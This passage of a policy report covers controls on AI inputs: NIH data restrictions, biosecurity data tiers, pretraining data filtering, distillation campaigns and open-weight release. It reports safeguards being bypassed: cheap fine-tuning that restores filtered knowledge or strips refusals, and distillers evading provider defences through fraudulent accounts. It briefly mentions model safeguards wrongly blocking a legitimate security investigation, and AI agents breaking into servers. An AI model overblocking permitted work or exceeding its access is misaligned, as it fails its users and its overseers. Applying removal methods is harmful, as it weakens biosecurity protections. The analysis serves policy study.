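Mondaq's *National Institutes of Health announces new restrictions* explains that much federally funded research is exempt from the bulk-data rule so that scientists do not face restrictions from several agencies on the same work. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, separately barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories starting 4 April 2025. The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and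 five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025) counts 21 affected databases, with data on genetic variation, cancer and neurodegenerative diseases.

Committees of NIH staff review each request. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed revising its wider policy on sharing genomic data. The proposal would require repositories to review requests before granting access, verify each applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a security standard. A website that only asks users to register would not qualify, according to the research-training provider CITI Program.

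The sanction in the April notice is exclusion, with no fine. NIH applied it to work already under way. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the agency was ending projects that involved researchers in those countries.

Approved users are a weak point because they can pass on datasets they have downloaded. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has recommended that NIH proactively monitor researchers' compliance. NIH has restricted the use of its controlled data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing security measures NIH controlled access data*. These models sometimes reproduce records from their training data, so publishing a model trained on controlled data could release some of that data.

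### Grading biological data by hazard

Both of these barriers protect data about people. For data about pathogens, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | A managed account, with logs and download limits |
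| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the specific use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural strains | Advance screening, with the tightest monitoring |

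Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to control access to the data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. They could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose a penalty for breaking the rules, though any law based on the scheme would need one.

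At the upper levels, researchers would use a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data and only checked results come out. In the terms used for chips and weights, the environment is a compartment with an access point.

Support for some form of data control is fairly broad. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *BioTIER* (2026), another grading scheme, sorts topics instead of datasets. It recommends that a very small set of topics be excluded from training data and that models refuse to discuss them with general users.

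The five-level scheme covers only new data, so the many viral sequences already online would stay there. Its designers expect measurements of what a virus does to be more useful for dangerous work than its sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce, and that the levels would need revising if these predictions work well enough.

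### Removing hazardous material before training

Developers can also keep hazardous material out of their own training data. O'Brien and colleagues listed key terms from biology papers relevant to weapons, then discarded every document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to assess each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced scores less than the best safeguards added after training did. The list also caught many harmless documents. In the final stage of training, a second check by a small AI classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

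Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered out ordinary medical content as a stand-in. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

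Filtering is less reassuring once anyone can download the weights, because an attacker can train the model further on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of that many steps at only about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text.

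Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for less than $80.

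That price matters because some developers have cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish their weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The British institute took part in the protein study.

A stronger method makes fine-tuning harder, but still not very hard. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting them. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the original training data, or perhaps a few hundred research articles.

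Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions about biological threats. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

Fine-tuning attacks would be harder if the removed data were not freely available. Maiwald and colleagues took their viral sequences from public databases. An attacker who had to steal the data or repeat the experiments would spend far more than $80. Access controls could therefore keep filtering effective for longer, but the protection would still be incomplete, because fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

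### The cost to science

Supporters of the NIH ban see it as protection against theft. *NIH Public Comment* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the agency must protect its genomic databases from Beijing. But the ban also bars cancer researchers at Chinese universities, whatever their project. Specialists in genetics and cancer said in Yicai Global's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* that the ban would harm important international work.

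Researchers who are allowed to apply may also face long waits. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide, and that appealing a refusal is difficult or impossible. They include deadlines and appeals in their own scheme to avoid these problems.

Delay would do the most harm in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, suggests that much early research on the virus would have fallen into level 3 or 4, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter human cells. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

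Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions during a major outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious the COVID-19 outbreak was. The essay calls for an exception that works quickly, without committee deliberations, but nobody can take back data released by mistake.

Supporters of graded access reply that data can be controlled without being kept secret. "Legitimate researchers should have access," said Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scheme's designers, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). She objects to posting sensitive data where nobody can track who downloads it. Some medical research already works this way. England's OpenSAFELY system lets approved researchers analyse health records without taking copies away.

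This reply is convincing when there are few datasets and decisions are quick, but less so for training large models. Existing research environments were not built for such training, and adding enough secure chips would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, since small laboratories could not afford their own.

### When data controls add something

Data controls can help most where controls on chips and weights are weak, as they are for specialised biological models. Training the largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues took about 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s at a single site abroad without a licence, enough to do that much computation in about five hours. Developers usually publish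 the weights of specialised biological models, so laboratory security does not help either, and data is the main input left to control.

For a general frontier model, controlling data adds much less. A rival can collect its own text, and chips are the scarcer input.

Even in biology, no country can control the data alone. If American laboratories restrict their measurements of a virus but a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar ones, developers everywhere can use those. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

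Data controls also depend on controlling the weights of any model trained on restricted data, because the model retains some of what it learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore not let researchers remove a model's weights from the secure environment if it was trained on the most hazardous data.

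## Do distillation and open-weight release defeat the barriers?

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gets around the barriers that protect model weights, because a provider has to send out outputs to sell its service. Publishing the weights removes those barriers altogether. Chips still matter in both cases, because a rival needs them to train on the outputs, and anyone who wants to serve a published model to many people needs them to run it.

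### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on its responses. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who devised it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now use it mostly to produce training data, often from their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

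The student can learn by imitating the teacher's answers. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts at them.

Distillation costs far less than original training because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments, the expert advice and the failed runs. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 words each would come to about 96 gigabytes of text, or 21 billion tokens. Training a trillion-parameter student on them once would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The 758 H100s at the limit of the November 2026 rule on rented chips could finish that in about five days, but a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them more than ten years.

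However, the student must already be a capable model, so its developer still has to pay for the long first stage of training. Learning by trial and error from the teacher's tasks also takes much more computing than imitating its answers, because the student has to attempt each task many times. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a laboratory needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This holds for the whole process of building a competitive model, but the imitation step alone needs few chips.

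A developer cannot copy a whole model through distillation. It gets only the model's answers to the questions it asks, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted in an April memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The original model's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over. A model trained on another model's helpful answers about chemistry does not learn to refuse dangerous questions unless its developer trains it to.

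### What the American companies observed

OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to distil OpenAI's models and those of other American laboratories. OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees (The News) and detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). It described its evidence as "indicative" of ongoing attempts (Defense One, 2026).

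Eleven days later, Anthropic reported finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed the accounts to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers | Request data that led to individual researchers |
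| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

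On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

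None of the six immediately answered requests for comment (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. Its spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral technique and that American developers had used it on Chinese models (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026).

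### What they inferred

The providers could see accounts, requests, payments and timing, and they inferred from these who was behind the accounts. The evidence for that inference is fairly strong, especially where several companies saw the same pattern. The providers could not see what happened to the answers afterwards.

The three agencies made the strongest claim, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development, not just a supplement. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions of words in a frontier model's first stage of training, but later stages use much less data and can greatly change a model's abilities, so the volume doesn't show whether distillation was central. Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the teacher's answers.

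Before the advisory came out, Toner testified that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, also written in the spring, supports sanctions against the companies but concedes that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any of them.

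Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It describes DeepSeek collecting data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, before either was released, and using it for R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The dispute over Kimi K3, a model Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026, also depends on timing. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public only 15 days before K3, too short a time to train a frontier model. But Fable had also been on sale for a few days in June, before the Commerce Department's order took it offline, and a developer can add a teacher model's answers at the end of training. Xian's reply is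 good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it does not rule out that Moonshot added some late in training.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. Some of that text could have come from public web pages, so the finding does not prove that Moonshot ran a distillation campaign.

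Whether distillation is theft is a separate question. According to Shen, several AI experts objected on X that a model's output is not copyrighted. Toner describes the campaigns as breaches of the providers' terms of service and thinks a trade-secret claim might be possible if a company has recreated a rival's training data.

### Defences at the interface and their cost

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The companies it accused of distillation used intermediaries that resell access through large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a programmer working with an AI tool might reach in a few weeks.

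Identity checks make each false account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Honest students and new companies must now provide more proof, although they often have the least paperwork.

**Looking for coordinated groups of accounts** works better than judging accounts one at a time. Accounts that share payment methods, send similar requests and run around the clock probably belong together. But a legitimate company's automated agents also run around the clock and send similar requests. If a provider had 100 million accounts and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag 100,000 honest customers, about four times the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic found. Toner warns that many defences will obstruct normal commercial use in this way.

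Sharing information would help providers detect distillation campaigns, since a campaign may be spread over several of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on distillation in April through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security reports that they shared little at first because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

**Withholding reasoning text** removes some of the most useful training material. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer. A provider can hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but the text may still leak through flaws such as the one in OpenAI's software reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for ordinary users, such as lawyers and engineers, to find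 mistakes in it.

**Altering the answers** is the most troubling of these measures for ordinary users. The three agencies advise providers to subtly change their responses to suspected distillers. Providers can also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A customer mistaken for a distiller may rely on the worse answers and never find out, whereas one who is blocked can complain. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that make answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it was still developing them in February.

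Together these defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop it, because every useful answer a model gives can also be used to train another model.

### Once the weights are public

Interface defences don't apply to a published model. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without false accounts because OpenAI had already released it for anyone to download.

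Anyone can copy, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits each it takes up 2.8 terabytes and can be downloaded in about six hours at 1 gigabit per second. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it is hard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

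Removing the safeguards is also easy. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under a term for models with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Closed models share part of this weakness. Gomes points to an experiment in which researchers undid a closed model's safety training through the provider's own customisation service for less than 20 cents. But the provider of a closed model can still act against users who misuse it. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Moonshot could not do the same to someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi on their own servers.

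### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies signed a letter against such restrictions, according to Lichtenberg (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that the number of companies soon passed 70 and had reached 235 by 2 August. They included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

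The letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes two main arguments about safety. The first is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, whereas many people can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses. The second is that defenders need models about as capable as the advanced AI that attackers use. The signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but they call for targeted legal and commercial measures against it instead of sweeping limits on distillation.

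The best evidence for the defenders' argument comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, its staff tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. Giving vetted security teams less restricted access to closed models might have solved this problem without the release of any weights, but only if Hugging Face had been vetted before the break-in.

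Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic a few days after the letter appeared. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

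Amodei disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This seems right for pandemic viruses. The balance is less clear in computer security, because defenders can also use AI to find flaws and can often fix them within days. Whether wide access favours defenders therefore depends on the capability, which is a reason to test each model before release.

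Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

Gomes makes a different case against restriction, arguing that people who cannot get open models lawfully and have no supervised alternative will turn to informal channels and to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows how easily people ignore an office rule, but not how many would seek out a banned model's weights. His point about poorer countries is stronger. Only about 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, so elsewhere an open model is often the only one that a government or company can run on its own machines.

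### Between closed and open

Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on what it can show about the model's safety. Developers could release weaker models freely, but would need credible evidence that they could manage the risks before releasing more capable ones. The industry has no common standard for this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

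**Staged release** starts with a smaller version or a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full model in November. The pause between stages gives researchers time to look for misuse. The last stage is still irreversible, and a pause helps little once a competitor has published something similar.

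**Download for vetted researchers** allows work that an online interface doesn't, such as studying a model's internals or testing whether its safeguards survive further training. But any recipient could leak the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. If 200 laboratories held a copy and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 87 per cent.

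For the most capable models, letting researchers run their experiments on the developer's servers is safer because the developer can end their access. However, outside researchers may not want to depend on the company whose model they are criticising.

### The chips an open model still needs

Downloading Kimi K3 is much easier than serving it to the public. At 8 bits per parameter, one copy fills five eight-chip H100 servers. The 95 servers that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without a licence would hold 19 copies. Moonshot itself ran short of computing power within days of the launch and had to stop accepting new users.

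Chip controls can therefore limit how many people or automated agents use a large open model at once. They do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy, and they become less effective each year as running models gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Developers can also distil a large open model into a smaller one that runs on an ordinary computer, without going through a provider that could refuse.

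A published model doesn't change after its release unless someone modifies it, and training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips even when the developer can train on a rival model's answers. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia GB300 servers and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. If Moonshot lost access to such chips, people could keep using Kimi K3 indefinitely, but the company would find it much harder to train the next version.

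## Can strong models be built without the controlled chips?

Developers can build strong models without the newest American chips, though usually some months after the leaders. Better training methods have helped them most. Chinese chipmakers still produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and the largest documented training runs linking computers over the ordinary internet have used less than a hundredth of the computation of a frontier run.

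### Doing the same with less computing

Developers keep finding algorithms and data that let them reach a given ability with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the gain as a multiplier:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take only about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A rule that applies from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP upwards would then miss models it was meant to cover. To keep covering them, officials would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year.

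Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year, and a 2025 guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's newer essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by looking only at models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model.

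The differences matter a great deal for a fixed threshold. The table takes an ability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and shows how long 758 H100s would need to reach it two years from now. That many chips is about the limit for one foreign site under the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
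| Twofold | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 years 8 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 months |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>24</sup> | 39 days |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 37 hours |

The estimates are shaky because few developers disclose how much compute they used and some of the statistical methods assume every laboratory's techniques are equally good. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

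Much of the gain seems to come from better data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early small language model, was trained to imitate a larger model and kept 97 per cent of that model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A developer can save compute this way only after someone else has built the larger model, so it helps followers more than leaders.

Other improvements help the leader at least as much. If an American laboratory has sixteen times as much compute as a Chinese one and both adopt a method that is ten times as efficient, the American laboratory still has sixteen times as much effective compute. Some methods widen the gap because they save more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient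 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Those runs were tiny, so the trend may not hold for frontier models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that researchers have to test such a method at many sizes to learn how much it helps, and laboratories with more chips can run more of those tests.

Rising efficiency is therefore a serious problem for a rule meant to keep everyone from getting a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, but a smaller problem for a rule meant to keep one country behind another.

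Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how fast from the prices of open-weight models, which should stay close to costs because many companies compete to host them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it puts the efficiency gain at about threefold a year. A country with a fixed stock of chips can therefore serve more users each year, but its rivals can also serve more with the chips they have.

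### What Chinese factories can supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI compares Huawei's expected position in 2026 with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
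| Memory speed of the same chip, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Transistors per square millimetre on the newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

At 8 bits, the Ascend 950 is only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Lithography mainly limits how good each chip is. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make its finest patterns with repeated exposures on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, against three months for similar work at TSMC. But SMIC has enough capacity to make large numbers of processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in 2025 that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that SMIC's advanced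 capacity would reach 45,000 a month by the end of that year.

Memory limits the number of chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory, which is good enough for processing a user's prompt but poorly suited to generating the answer, because the chip must fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

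If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of its forecast for Nvidia in 2028.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked on a podcast in spring 2026 why China could not simply connect four or ten times as many weaker chips, given its plentiful energy. Huawei already links 384 chips into a single system and plans systems of 8,192. But China makes too few AI chips for this to work at a national scale, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes Epoch AI's satellite study of one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its roughly 113,000 Ascend chips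 have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Large models can be trained on Ascend chips, though. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them. Most developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of the computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

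### Training across many sites

A developer that cannot assemble one large cluster might combine several small ones, but the connections between them could be too slow. Chips in a cluster normally pool their results after every step of training, and a step may last only seconds. For a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per number, each exchange between sites would move about 1 terabyte, which takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the computation in each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend almost 99 per cent of their time waiting.

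Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their weights and apply the average.
4. They begin again from the shared result.

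With 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, the chips would work for 83 minutes and then wait for 13, leaving them idle about 14 per cent of the time. Compressing the updates to an eighth of their size would cut the idle time to about 2 per cent. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. DeepMind found little or no such loss with eight groups of chips, but its models were small.

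Larger runs have followed. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The chips were busy about 83 per cent of the time, and the run took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the usual estimate. The company's main run of this kind in 2025, INTELLECT-2, used scattered chips to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model through trial and error, which needs less communication between chips than training from scratch.

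Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its chips exchanged updates for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computation, which took up 5 to 6 per cent of their time. Its developers called it the largest training run of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that several frontier models of 2025 exceeded.

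Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but it did so over its own fast private network. Splitting training this way helps a company that has plenty of chips but too little electricity in any one place. It is little evidence of what a developer could do with borrowed chips and ordinary connections.

Spreading a run across sites also doesn't supply any extra chips, but it can get round rules based on the size of a single site. Ten foreign data centres with 700 rented H100s each could together perform about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, after a 15 per cent loss. That is enough for a capable model but less than a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup>. BIS could argue that ten sites training one model count as a single linked group under the November rule, but it would first have to notice them. Each site would draw little power for this work, although regular bursts of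 outgoing data would be a clue.

### How far behind are the resulting models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. In an October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found about twice that lag in cybersecurity. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

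Part of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index, finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it, and counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the figure rises by one every day until someone releases a better open model. An average over many months is therefore higher than a figure measured at a launch. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in an analysis published in May.

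The measured gap also depends on the choice of test, because developers can prepare their models for public tests but not for private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. That analysis predates the latest models, but public tests probably still overstate the ability of models tuned to public rankings.

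Open models also lag further behind at some tasks than others. They were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap than Barry did. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

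Amodei is comparing countries, not open models with closed ones. The two comparisons differ because Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American, and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, which fits his range well. Amodei may also be thinking of unreleased American models. Raschka leaves those out, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

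Someone with few chips faces a longer lag than any of these figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a September study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla suggested using at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3.

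### Did the controls fail?

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, started this debate. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its level, and it cost about a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's o1. Many people concluded that export controls had failed.

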